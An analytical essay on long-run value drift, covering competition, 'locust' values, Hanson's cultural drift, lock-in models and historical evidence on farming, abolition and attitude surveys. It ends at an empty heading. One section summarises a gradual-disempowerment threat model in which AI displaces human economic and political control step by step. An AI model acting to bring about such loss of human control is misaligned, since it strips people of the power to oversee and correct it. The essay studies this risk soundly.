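Assadi names three conditions, any of which could keep competition from determining the future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. Strong coordination between states, or whatever actors matter by then, could do the same without a world government. And if defense were much easier than attack, each group could live as it liked because rivals couldn't take its territory.

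If none of these exists, he finds it difficult to see what would prevent an evolutionary future. That gives a lower bound on its probability:

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage, given no world government and no strong coordination)

Assadi lets readers choose the probabilities. Someone who doubts that any of these conditions will hold might choose 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, which gives a lower bound of about 0.50. Someone who gives even odds at every step gets 0.125. Both figures assume that humanity doesn't go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI first. If there is a 10% chance of either outcome happening first, the 0.50 falls to 0.45.

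He concludes that a person needs a specific set of very confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility. This slightly overstates the confidence needed. With three equal factors, each must be below about 0.22 to push the bound below 1%, so the person must be at least 78% sure at every step that the safeguard will exist. That is a high level of confidence, but many people have it about politics.

The bound is harder to estimate than it looks because it depends on conditional probabilities. If no world government ever forms because states never learn to trust each other, the same distrust would probably prevent strong coordination too. A reader who began with even odds on each of the three conditions might raise the chance of no strong coordination to 0.7 and the chance of no strong defensive advantage to 0.8, which would increase her bound from 0.125 to 0.28.

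### How likely the safeguards are

The historical evidence about world government is mixed. The largest political units have grown from bands of foragers to superpowers, so a world state might be the next step. But no state has ever ruled the whole world. Assadi adds that even a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life.

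A sudden change in economic growth might also let one country conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% today to, say, 95%. But several countries might speed up together, in which case the balance of power would hardly change.

People sometimes coordinate well without a government forcing them to. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. Rival states have a harder problem, because neither can commit itself to keeping a deal in the future. If two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they could in principle split whatever they are disputing 60–40 and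 avoid the war. But the favoured country would be stronger once it had its 60%, and could then demand more.

Technology might help with this. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. Each side would need to be sure that the other hadn't sabotaged the robots, and a programming contest in 2015 suggests how hard that could be. Contestants had to hide a way to cheat in innocent-looking code for a device that inspects nuclear weapons. The winner's program worked normally in tests, but in a real inspection it could pass off an object containing very little fissile material as a warhead.

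Assadi is not convinced that AI systems will solve the trust problem by showing each other their code, as some futurists expect. If those systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little about each other's intentions from reading the code.

Defensive advantage has at least one precedent. Before ocean navigation improved, the sea protected foragers on some remote islands, possibly including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, from the farming peoples who displaced foragers elsewhere. The distances between stars or galaxies might protect future groups in the same way.

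### When competition does not win

The lower bound holds only if competition wins every time all three safeguards are missing. Assadi states this condition openly, but it is a big one. Let *B* be the product of his three probabilities, *q* the chance of an evolutionary future when there are no safeguards, and *s* the chance when there is at least one. Then:

*P*(evolutionary future) = *Bq* + (1 − *B*)*s*

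His bound comes from setting *q* at 1 and *s* at its minimum of 0. If *q* is instead 0.6 and *s* is 0.1, the reader whose bound was 0.50 gets a probability of 0.35, which is below her supposed minimum. The reader whose bound was 0.125 gets 0.16.

There are good reasons to put *q* below 1. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive. Constitutions and religions keep features for centuries that don't obviously help anyone compete.

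Assadi thinks this freedom may be temporary. Most people now live well above subsistence, but growth in income per person must stop if a fixed stock of resources can produce only a limited amount of wealth. Population could then catch up, and people struggling to survive would have less to spare for their ideals. Technology also now changes too fast for selection to spread the best institutions for one level of technology before the next arrives. If technology stops improving, selection will have enough time to spread the institutions best suited to it.

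These arguments are reasons to expect stronger competition in the far future, but strong competition doesn't remove every disadvantageous trait. An ideal that puts its holders at a disadvantage can survive if the disadvantage is small, or if they are unusually good at something else. A safeguard may also fail after it arrives. For example, a world government could collapse or never use its power, so *s* should be above 0.

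An evolutionary future also doesn't have to be bad. Assadi notes that the present world contains many good things despite being largely the product of evolutionary processes. He worries that the fittest future is unlikely to be the best one, because fitness and goodness are different properties. But the expected loss may be small. If a chosen future would be worth 0.3 and an evolutionary one 0.2, a 50% chance of the evolutionary one lowers expected value by only 0.05.

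### Competing now and being good later

People with good values could save, build and fight as hard as anyone else while the competition lasts, then act on those values once they are safe. Assadi traces this reply to Carl Shulman in 2012 and Paul Christiano in 2013, who both write about AI and the long-run future, and cites Brian Tomasik as a sceptic.

Patience can make a group much richer over time. For example, two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. One spends 2% of its wealth each year on its ideals, and the other reinvests everything. After 200 years, the patient group is about 47 times as rich as the other. If it cares about the far future, it loses very little by waiting. On this view, competition should eliminate people who want to enjoy themselves now, and patient altruists should do fairly well.

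Christiano later called the general idea the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Roughly, it holds that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy any strategy their rivals use. In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith asks when this is false. His standard example of when it holds is a contest between a utilitarian and an agent that wants paperclips. Both gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in what they build at the end.

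Carlsmith asks whether good values might lose because of what they are, and he first sets aside two easier problems. One is that human workers will almost certainly be unable to compete with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human work better or more cheaply. This need not matter for values, because AI systems could do all the labour on behalf of human values, just as a parent's values direct the work of a security guard she hires for her children. The other problem is that pointing an AI system at a good goal might be harder than pointing it at a bad one. Carlsmith supposes that engineers have solved this.

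He also warns against confusing this with races that hurt everybody. Two groups might waste vast resources hurrying to settle space when both would rather go slowly. Since both would gain from agreeing to slow down, there is some hope that they will, especially with better technology for enforcing promises, but no such agreement is available if one side wants the race.

### Values that are good at winning

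Carlsmith's example of such a side is one with "locust-like" values, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. If burning up a whole galaxy let an expanding civilisation reach the next one 1% faster, a utilitarian and the paperclip-maker would still refuse, because they want to use the galaxy for something. The locust would burn it, and on a journey of a billion years it would arrive about ten million years ahead of them. They can't copy this strategy without destroying what they were competing for, and they have nothing to offer the locust in exchange for stopping.

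The strategy-stealing assumption can fail in more ordinary ways too. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective way to win may involve tyranny or a lot of suffering. People who care about biological humans have fragile bodies to protect, and people who take time to consider what is right may fall behind people who don't. Carlsmith notes that the economic success of liberal societies reassures many people, but about a century of data covers only a small sample of possible political systems.

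One item on his list is that some agents may not care what their successors value. A civilisation that does care has to check that every new colony and copied mind shares its values before releasing it, while an indifferent one can expand at once. The indifferent civilisation's values will soon change, but its descendants will own the territory. Competition could therefore favour indifference to value drift, which would cause more drift.

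Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests two more failures in a comment under the talk. A race to launch space probes might favour people who reflect less. Someone with few resources might also be able to ruin the universe for everyone by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse in the state of empty space that spreads outwards and destroys everything it reaches.

A questioner at the talk pointed out that some of these disadvantages could hurt bad agents as much as good ones. Carlsmith admitted that his argument is slightly unfair, since he can search all possible values and pick ones that beat his own. Real competition might never produce a locust, but he expects there could still be a gradient towards them. Someone who comes to value money or power for its own sake may gain a slight edge over someone who wants it for a purpose, and small edges add up under selection. This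 is plausible, but the loss depends a lot on how steep the gradient is, which nobody has measured.

Carlsmith allows that a locust world could have some value. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent. If consciousness comes with any mind that can model itself and its surroundings, there would be plenty of consciousness. Some kinds of cooperation might survive because they are useful. He is less hopeful about pleasure, beauty and kindness to the weak, and there would still be war.

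He still thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be terrible, and that society therefore shouldn't simply allow it. He concludes that the best futures would need substantial control over locust-like competitors. This frightens him, because a government strong enough to stop dangerous values from ever gaining power could also stop everything else it disliked.

### An estimate of 20%

Another comment under the talk, probably also by Greenblatt, disputes how much would be lost without such controls. The commenter thinks there is about an 80% chance that conflict in space mostly favours the defender, and so expects that about 20% of the value would be lost if nothing were done about locusts.

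The argument is mainly that stars are so far apart that moving an army between them would be slow and take a lot of resources. Whoever reaches a place first could therefore hold it by devoting a small fraction of its resources to defence, while an attacker would have to use far more. The author concedes that the most efficient giant structures in space might be easy targets, which would take more resources to defend. The estimate also leaves out vacuum decay, and the author thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that agents could trigger it.

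The 20% therefore depends on a judgement about military technology that doesn't exist yet. It also simplifies by treating the loss as total if attackers have the advantage and zero if defenders do. But a defensive advantage protects whoever arrives first, and locusts prioritise speed. If they reached 30% of the resources before anyone else, the expected loss would be 44% (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1).

Some optimists Carlsmith knows reply that everyone will travel at close to the maximum possible speed anyway, so locusts would gain little lead. If they are right, the expected loss should stay near 20%. It should be much lower for anyone who doubts that locusts will appear, falling to 2% if the chance that they do is 10%.

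### Losing control without a fight

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans might lose control of society long before any contest over galaxies, without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread them. If AI takes over these roles, institutions can flourish while serving people badly.

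Humans might start to lose power when a company replaces its staff with AI because AI is cheaper. Its competitors then have to do the same. Governments collect more of their revenue from automated companies and less from wages, which gives them less reason to please voters. The companies use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-made media influences what voters want. Each step makes the earlier ones harder to reverse, even if no one involved wants humans to lose power.

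This gives a mechanism for control, and to some extent for persistence, since people who have lost their economic and political leverage can't easily regain their position. It explains less about what kind of values would take over. Carlsmith thinks the clearest way to state the paper's underlying worry is that good values may be at a competitive disadvantage even after technical alignment succeeds.

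His distinction between labour and the values directing it also suggests an objection. People who own shares in AI companies can be rich without working, and people with loyal and capable AI agents can still vote, sue and lobby. People who lose their jobs therefore lose control only if they also lose these other sources of influence.

Kulveit and colleagues can reply that property and votes are worth only as much as the institutions that protect them, and those institutions face the same pressures. Pensioners are a test case because most do no paid work, yet in many countries they have a lot of property and political power. But they live among younger people who love them, share a culture with them and expect to grow old themselves. AI systems would have none of these reasons to protect people's property and power unless someone built them in.

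### Too little selection

Hanson fears almost the opposite. In his work on cultural drift, including *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that human cultures acquired useful values mainly through selection between groups, as groups with harmful habits shrank or copied more successful neighbours. Such selection works only if there are many separate cultures, harmful habits put groups at a real disadvantage, and values change slowly enough for selection to remove harmful ones.

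He thinks the last few centuries have damaged all of these. Travel, trade and mass media have merged a huge number of small peasant cultures into something close to one global culture. Wealth and peace let societies survive mistakes that would once have destroyed them. Circumstances and values also change much faster than they used to. His main example of a resulting mistake is low fertility, since a culture that doesn't replace its members can't last unless it keeps recruiting from elsewhere. He thinks small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, might eventually make up most of the world's population.

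Hanson's standard is whether a culture can survive, but most people would judge the future differently. Fertility has fallen partly because women have more education and more control over their lives. Someone who values this change may accept that it is maladaptive in Hanson's sense and still call it moral progress. She should still worry if Hanson is right about which groups will replace her society, because they may not share her view.

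Hanson argues that weak selection lets values drift, which supports the claim that values will change. But he fears too little selection, while Assadi and Carlsmith fear too much. If someone thinks a large loss is 40% likely under weak selection and 40% likely under strong selection, her overall estimate should be 40%, whatever odds she gives to each condition. Adding the two figures to get 80% would wrongly assume that selection can be both too weak and too strong in the same society during the same period.

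Both arguments can be right, but about different times or different parts of society. Assadi's own account implies that selection is weak while people are rich and technology keeps changing, and that it could become severe after growth ends. Values might drift for a few centuries, and competition might then select the fittest of those that remain. Similarly, whole cultures may face little selection today while companies, ideas and AI systems face a lot.

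Even so, people who accept the two arguments will disagree about what to do. Assadi sees a world government as one way to avoid an evolutionary future, but to someone with Hanson's worries, it would remove what little competition between cultures is left. Assadi acknowledges the problem and cites Hanson's observation that organisms, legal systems, software and firms all seem to rot with age. A world government might rot too, and it would have no rivals to replace it.

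### How long a change lasts

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, gives a simple model of how long the effects of an action last. Suppose an action today makes the world more likely to be in a good state a thousand years from now. Before then, unrelated events may move the world into or out of that state, regardless of the action. After such an event, the action no longer makes any difference. If these events occur at a steady rate, the action's expected effect shrinks exponentially over time.

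The same model applies to a change in values. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 0.5% chance that some later event cancels the change's effects. The expected share of the effect that remains after *t* years is 0.995^*t*, which is 61% after a century and 0.7% after a millennium. The expected total effect over all future years is the same as if the change lasted in full for 200 years and then disappeared.

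The possibility of lock-in alters this completely:

| Chance that the change locks in at once | Surviving after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Average over a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 61% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Over a million years, even a 1% chance of lock-in contributes about 50 times as much to the expected effect as the 99% chance of no lock-in. Uncertainty about how fast the effect fades matters in a similar way, and Tarsney finds that the lowest plausible rates dominate the expected value. If the annual rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 0.005%, about 48% of the effect is expected to remain after 1,000 years.

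Rapid drift makes it more likely that future people will have strange values, but also that their descendants will replace those values. This makes it hard to infer a large permanent loss from how quickly values have changed, unless lock-in follows.

A loss can also persist while values keep changing. A random walk along a line always returns to its starting point eventually, but one in three dimensions has only about a 34% chance of ever returning, and the chance is smaller with more dimensions. If values have as many dimensions as Yudkowsky thinks, a civilisation could keep changing for ever and never come close to present values again. No single change would cause much of the loss, so to prevent it people would have to stop or steer the drift as a whole.

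Timing matters as well. The table assumes that lock-in happens immediately or not at all. Suppose instead that lock-in has a constant annual chance *ℓ* and cancellation a constant annual chance *c*, with both chances small. The probability that a change locks in before something cancels it is:

*ℓ* / (*ℓ* + *c*)

If a change in values has a 0.1% chance each year of being locked in and a 0.5% chance of being cancelled, it has about a 17% chance of being locked in before it is cancelled. If values changed ten times faster and nothing else did, that chance would fall to about 2%. If the technology needed for lock-in also came ten times sooner, the chance would stay at about 17%. Hanson's prediction that everything will speed up therefore doesn't settle whether a change is likely to last.

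### Whether lock-in is possible

Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and partly because writing preserves only some of what people thought. These causes could disappear. Assadi points out that AGI systems needn't age or die, and that error correction could protect detailed information about values for as long as anyone wanted to keep it. If a system's goals did drift, its owners might restore an earlier copy. Drugs that stopped ageing could similarly allow human rulers to stay in office for ever.

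A global dictatorship might be especially stable. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that such a regime would have no foreign rivals to fall behind and no better society abroad to make it look bad. It could simply avoid all change, which is easier than working out which changes are safe.

Lock-in can also happen without a dictator. If technology stops improving, the practices that outcompete others at that level of technology may keep doing so indefinitely. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will also separate groups of galaxies until they can no longer affect each other. Outsiders will then be unable to displace the values that prevail in a group.

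One argument against harmful values lasting forever is that a government trying to make itself permanent would have to foresee a great deal. Carlsmith notes that it must handle internal conflicts and unexpected changes in its surroundings. Selection also goes on at every level of a society, and it is hard even to say what stopping all of it would mean. Carlsmith isn't sure that technology will eventually reach a limit, after which people can shape the world however they like, as many futurists assume.

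Backups of values have limits too. Error correction can keep a file identical for a billion years, but it can't make later minds interpret it the same way. Somebody also has to decide to restore the old copy. If the people in charge have come to hold different values, they may prefer to keep them, much as few people today would restore the values of the fourteenth century.

Preserving values can also conflict with holding on to power, because a civilisation that forbids risky new kinds of mind may fall behind one that allows them. A world government could ban such rivals on Earth, but once settlers leave for other stars, its orders would take years to reach them and its police would take longer. Aliens might undo all these efforts, although Carlsmith guesses that none are close enough to matter.

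On balance, the arguments that advanced technology could preserve a set of values are stronger than the arguments that anyone could protect those values from every rival. AGI might help with both, but even a society with perfect records and loyal machines could lose a war, and winning every war wouldn't prevent a society from changing its values. Lock-in requires avoiding both defeat and a change in values for a very long time. Nobody knows enough to assign it a probability near 0 or near 1, and in Tarsney's model even a few per cent is enough to dominate an estimate of the long-run loss.

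Lock-in makes value drift disastrous only if it happens after values have become harmful. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of lock-in, and a 20% chance that harmful values are dominant if lock-in happens, should put the chance of a loss locked in this way at 10%.

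## History and surveys of changing values

Theory can't settle whether competition will make future values worse, or for how long, but past societies at least show how fast values have changed and how long the changes lasted. The oldest detailed case is the rise of farming, which began about twelve thousand years ago and is Assadi's main historical example.

### The rise of farming

According to Assadi, farming fed larger populations, which tended to win fights over territory, and foragers had to leave, die or take up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone farmed. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake humans ever made, and Assadi objects only that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it.

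This account would be much weaker if farming had simply been an easier way to live, since foragers would then have had a good reason to switch. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, compared the calories that foragers and farmers get from an hour of work, using records of recent foragers and of farmers with hand tools, along with archaeological evidence. For farmers, the return is:

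*c\** = *K f c μ* / [*H* (*p* + *s*(1 + *δd*))]

*K* is the harvest in kilograms and *H* the hours of cultivation. *f* is the share of the grain that is edible after processing, *c* is the calories in a kilogram of it, and *μ* is a discount for the risk of a bad year. In the denominator, *p* is the processing time for each hour of cultivation, and *s* allows for grain that rots in storage or must be kept as seed. The last term accounts for the delay, where *δ* is the annual discount rate and *d* the average delay in years.

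Suppose an hour in the field yields a kilogram of grain, 70% of it edible, at 3,400 calories per kilogram. That looks like 2,380 calories an hour. But suppose each hour of cultivation also requires an hour of husking and grinding, *s* is 1.2, and people wait nine months to eat. With Bowles's risk discount of 0.92 and a discount rate of 2%, the true return is about 990 calories. (The other inputs are illustrations.)

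Foragers faced fewer of these problems. They ate many wild species, which rarely all failed together, so Bowles puts their risk discount at 0.98. The Santa Fe Institute (2011) summarised his result as showing that foragers were about 50% more productive than farmers. Most of the biases in his data favour the farmers. Recent farmers have metal tools and crops improved over thousands of years, while recent foragers mostly live on poor land because farmers took the better land. Bowles suggests that farming may have spread because it increased population and military strength, which fits Assadi's account well.

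### Whether early farmers were less healthy

The health evidence is more mixed. According to Discover, a 1984 survey by Cohen and Armelagos found declining health in 19 of 21 societies that took up farming. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review in which 14 analyses from several continents found that people became shorter. Adults are shorter if they were hungry or often ill as children, so height is a rough measure of health. But height also depends on genes, and migrants replaced much of Europe's population when farming arrived.

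Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to these predictions, people of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were 3.82 cm shorter than earlier foragers (*P* = 0.040). After a further adjustment for ancestry, the gap fell to 2.82 cm, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight (*P* = 0.12). Only 23 of the 167 people lived before farming, and the DNA scores explained only about 8% of the variation in height. The study is therefore modest evidence for a decline in height.

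*Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) examined a much larger sample of 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions. In some regions, people were already getting smaller before they began farming. In the Levant and China, where local people domesticated their own plants and combined farming with foraging for a long time, height stayed stable.

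Farming probably made people less healthy in many places, but not everywhere. In the exceptions, the Levant and China, people may have had more control over how quickly they changed their way of life. If so, much of the harm came from how farming spread rather than from farming itself, but two regions are too few to establish this.

### How farming spread

Farming could have spread across Europe because foragers copied their farming neighbours or because farmers moved in. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, simulated both processes and compared the results with the ancestry of 618 Neolithic Europeans. Farming advanced by about a kilometre a year. The simulations matched the ancestry data only if farmers and foragers had very few children together and fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager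 to farming in any given year.

Farming, then, spread mostly because farmers had more descendants, who ended up with the land, and not because foragers were persuaded to take it up. This is a historical example of the earlier point about control, that different people can come to run a society without anyone changing their mind.

It is less clear how much the two groups fought. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, used 67 prehistoric genomes to study the route from Anatolia into central Europe. They estimate that the farmers' effective population, a measure of breeding numbers based on genetic diversity, was about five times the foragers', but that competition between the groups on the northern part of the route was only about 15% to 33% of the maximum their model allowed. They assumed full competition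 further south, so they could not have found weak competition there. Farmers and foragers lived near each other for many generations, in some places for thousands of years, and increasingly had children together.

The arrival of farming seems to have been more brutal in Scandinavia. Research led by Lund University, reported by ZME Science, concluded that violence and disease nearly wiped out the foragers there within a few generations of the first farmers arriving about 5,900 years ago. Assadi's story of farmers winning fights may therefore be accurate for some regions but not others. His broader claim doesn't depend on farmers winning fights, because a group that grows faster can take over a continent without winning many battles.

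Farming also declined at times. *Trade, immiserising growth and the long-term neolithisation process* (Svizzero, 2015) describes the Pitted Ware culture of northern Europe, whose people lived mainly on food from the sea between 3300 and 2300 BC, in a region where others had farmed since 4000 BC. *Archaeology* reports a study suggesting that farmers in Norway went back to hunting and fishing until the Bronze Age, though *Science Norway* notes that there is no direct evidence that they had farmed earlier.

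The exception lasted a thousand years, but farming eventually prevailed there too. *Spread of the cycles* gives one reason such changes are hard to undo. Fields and pastures permanently alter the land and leave less of it for foragers, so farming tends to spread even where it is no more productive than foraging.

### Whether values or technology came first

These changes are evidence of value drift only if values changed too, and they support the worry about drift much more strongly if values helped cause them. Garfinkel thinks values largely followed technology and economics.

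In a reply under his post *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, a commenter, apparently him, writes that the average society in AD 1000 was very different from the average society in 10,000 BC. The commenter estimates that the difference would have been less than half as large without technological and economic change, but admits that this is an intuitive guess. It would be hard to test, since no group of societies spent those eleven thousand years without new technology.

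Another participant offers the counterexample that vegetarianism has for centuries been much more common in India than in China, including southern China, where the climate and crops are more similar to India's. Factory farming is plausibly one of the larger sources of suffering that humans cause, so this difference in values could matter a great deal. The person replying accepts the example and adds that Europe has been mainly Christian and the Middle East mainly Muslim for over a thousand years, but maintains that over long enough periods, the available technology has more influence on which kinds of society appear and survive.

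Both sides could be right about the facts. Even if technology explains most of the differences between societies, it might not explain most of the difference in how good they are. Suppose culture accounts for a tenth of the differences between two societies, including the difference in how they treat animals. Someone who thinks animal suffering outweighs everything else could then attribute nearly all of the difference in value to culture.

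Past causes may also be a poor guide to future ones. One participant expects values to matter more as people gain more power over their surroundings. A forager who disliked farming could do little about it, whereas a rich society with advanced technology can do many things simply because it wants to, so its values should explain more of what happens. Another comment suggests that random drift would become more important if selection got much weaker.

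### The abolition of slavery

Abolition is a better test of whether values can change a society by themselves. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to end slavery in most of its empire. Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so in 1888.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that abolition was contingent: it could plausibly not have happened. He draws heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Brown asks why an organised British campaign appeared only in the 1780s, although many people had disliked slavery long before. Brown argues that losing the American colonies made the British doubt the morality of their empire, and that opposing the slave trade became a way to restore its reputation. Quakers and evangelicals who already cared about the issue then had an audience. Without the American war,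 there might have been no such campaign for a long time.

Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation of British abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the Caribbean sugar colonies were in decline and that an industrialising Britain had less and less to gain from protecting them. On this view, the abolitionists succeeded because slavery was no longer profitable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade.

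Abolition also cost Britain a lot. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that its sixty-year campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost about 1.8% of national income a year. The government also paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, around 40% of its annual spending. These costs make it hard to explain abolition as Britain giving up something it no longer needed.

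But this refutes only the simplest economic explanation. Industrial growth might have made abolition likely by making Britain rich enough to afford it, or by creating a middle class with the time and money to campaign. Slavery could also end in other ways. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by revolution before Britain banned the slave trade, and Russia freed its serfs in 1861 for largely domestic reasons.

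Abolition could therefore have been likely even if the British campaign might easily never have happened. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the campaign would never get started, and a 30% chance that, without it, slavery would still be legal and widespread today. The chance of a modern world with widespread legal slavery would then have been only 9%. To defend a much higher figure, MacAskill needs evidence that the other routes to abolition would probably have failed too. Counting the countries that abolished slavery doesn't settle this, because Britain pressed many of them to do it.

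Twentieth-century history gives some support to his side. Nazi Germany had more than seven million foreign workers by 1944, most of them there by force, and the Soviet Union ran a huge system of labour camps. Industrial economies can evidently use forced labour when their rulers want it. Neither regime lasted a century, though, and Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war.

There is fairly strong evidence that moral beliefs affected when and how slavery ended, but weaker evidence that slavery would have lasted indefinitely without them. This is enough to show that values can sometimes determine how a society uses its resources, even at a large cost. It also gives reason to doubt that moral progress happens automatically as countries get richer.

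### Attitudes that last for centuries

Some economists try to measure how long attitudes last by comparing places with different histories. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied about 320 German towns. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many of the towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them. Nearly six centuries later, in the 1920s, about 8% of the towns with a medieval pogrom had another attack on Jews, compared with about 1% of the rest. The towns with medieval pogroms also gave more votes to the Nazi Party.

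This result is striking because many German towns expelled their Jews and kept them out for centuries in between. If the explanation is right, parents passed on a hatred of people their children might never meet. Voigtländer and Voth also found that antisemitism persisted less in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, which suggests that outsiders can weaken old attitudes.

The economist Morgan Kelly (2019) argues in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* that many such findings could be statistical accidents. Places near each other tend to be alike in wealth, religion, soil and other ways, so a study of 400 districts has much less information than it seems to. In an extreme case, if the districts formed 20 regions, each made up of 20 identical districts, there would be only 20 real observations. Counting them as 400 would make the standard error too small by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.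 A *t*-statistic of 1, which is almost no evidence of an effect, would then appear as 4.5, which looks overwhelming.

Kelly examined 27 persistence studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical variable in each with artificial noise that, like real data, took similar values in neighbouring places. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real variable did. He also found that the historical variables could often "explain" noise.

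Defenders of this research can point to studies that compare close neighbours. These are safer because broad regional patterns can't easily explain a difference between two towns a short distance apart, and Voigtländer and Voth include such a comparison. Researchers can also check whether the same pattern appears where the proposed cause was absent. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that Africans whose ancestors' ethnic groups lost more people to the slave trade trust others less today. They also found that Africans who live further from the coast, where the slave ships were, trust others more. They found no such relationship outside Africa, which is hard to explain if distance from the sea makes people trusting for some unrelated reason.

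These replies defend the better studies but not the whole literature. The literature also has a selection problem that no correction to standard errors can fix. Economists look for persistence where they suspect it, and few people write papers about medieval attitudes that disappeared. The studies therefore show that some attitudes can last for centuries, but they provide little evidence about what fraction do.

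Even the longest of these effects is short compared with the future at stake. If an attitude had a 50% chance of surviving each 600-year period, it would have about a 1% chance of lasting 4,000 years. To last a million years, it would need something much stronger than parents teaching their children, such as the forms of lock-in discussed earlier.

### Four decades of surveys

Surveys measure values directly but go back only a few decades. The largest is the World Values Survey, which since 1981 has asked people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, work, politics and other topics. It typically runs in waves several years apart, with at least a thousand respondents per country.

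One reversal in these surveys shows the risk of extending a trend very far. In *Giving Up on God* (2020), the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who led the survey for many years, compared 49 countries. People became more religious in 33 of them between 1981 and 2007, but less religious in 43 of them between about 2007 and 2019. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in 2007 would have got the direction wrong for most of these countries within about a decade.

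In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) found that values moved apart worldwide between 1981 and 2022, based on survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. The gap grew most for values about tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest. However, countries near each other became more similar.

This weakens the hope that wealth and communication will soon bring everyone to the same values. It also fits Hanson's picture of a random walk, in which separate societies should diverge. But it conflicts with his claim that the world is merging into something close to one culture, at least for the values the survey covers. He could reply that elites everywhere now agree on much that the survey doesn't cover.

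Divergence over forty years can also be temporary. If support for some freedom rises from 20% to 80% over thirty years in one country, and the same change begins thirty years later in another, the gap between them grows from zero to 60 points and then closes. A survey covering only the first thirty years would show strong divergence, even though both countries eventually reach 80%.

In principle, we can test whether values follow a random walk by comparing how far they move over periods of different lengths. If each year's change is independent and has variance σ², the variance of the total change over *k* years is *k*σ², so the typical distance travelled is twice as large over forty years as over ten. If something pulls values back towards a fixed point, the distance eventually stops growing. Even a weak pull would therefore matter greatly for long-run forecasts. But surveys that began in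 1981 contain only two separate twenty-year periods, so they can't distinguish a true random walk from one with a weak pull that takes a century to show.

### Changed minds and new generations

A society's values can change because individuals change their minds, or because people with old values die and people with new ones grow up. The second process can be fast. If 15% of the population is replaced over a decade, and 20% of those who die supported some policy while 80% of the newcomers do, support rises by nine percentage points even if nobody changes their mind.

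To separate the two, researchers need panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) analysed answers to 183 questions from the US General Social Survey. The panels ran between 2006 and 2014. Each began with about two thousand people, with three interviews per person over four years. Many people changed their answers between interviews, but most of these changes seem to have been temporary or due to measurement error. The results fit better with the idea that people settle into their values early than that they keep updating them. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among young people and on prominent public issues.

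Dawn Michelle Baunach (2012), in *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010*, found that US support for same-sex marriage, a very prominent issue, rose from just over a tenth of adults to nearly half. She attributes about two-thirds of the change to shifts within generations and about a third to younger generations replacing older ones. Her data come from separate samples of each generation rather than repeated interviews with the same people, but the shift within generations is so large that many people must have changed their minds.

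Kiley and Vaisey's results give some support to Assadi's suggestion that a society run by ageless people or AI systems might keep its values, though only for humans. If adults rarely change their values, removing death would remove an important source of change.

It wouldn't remove all of it, though. Suppose ageless people each had a 0.5% chance per year of permanently changing their minds about some question. A four-year panel survey would miss this, because only about 2% of people would change their minds in that time. Over 500 years, about 92% would. The stability of adults' values over a few years is therefore weak evidence that immortal adults' values would be stable. It is even weaker evidence about AI systems, because their makers could quickly restore an earlier copy or rewrite the systems' goals.

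### Testing the comparison with farming

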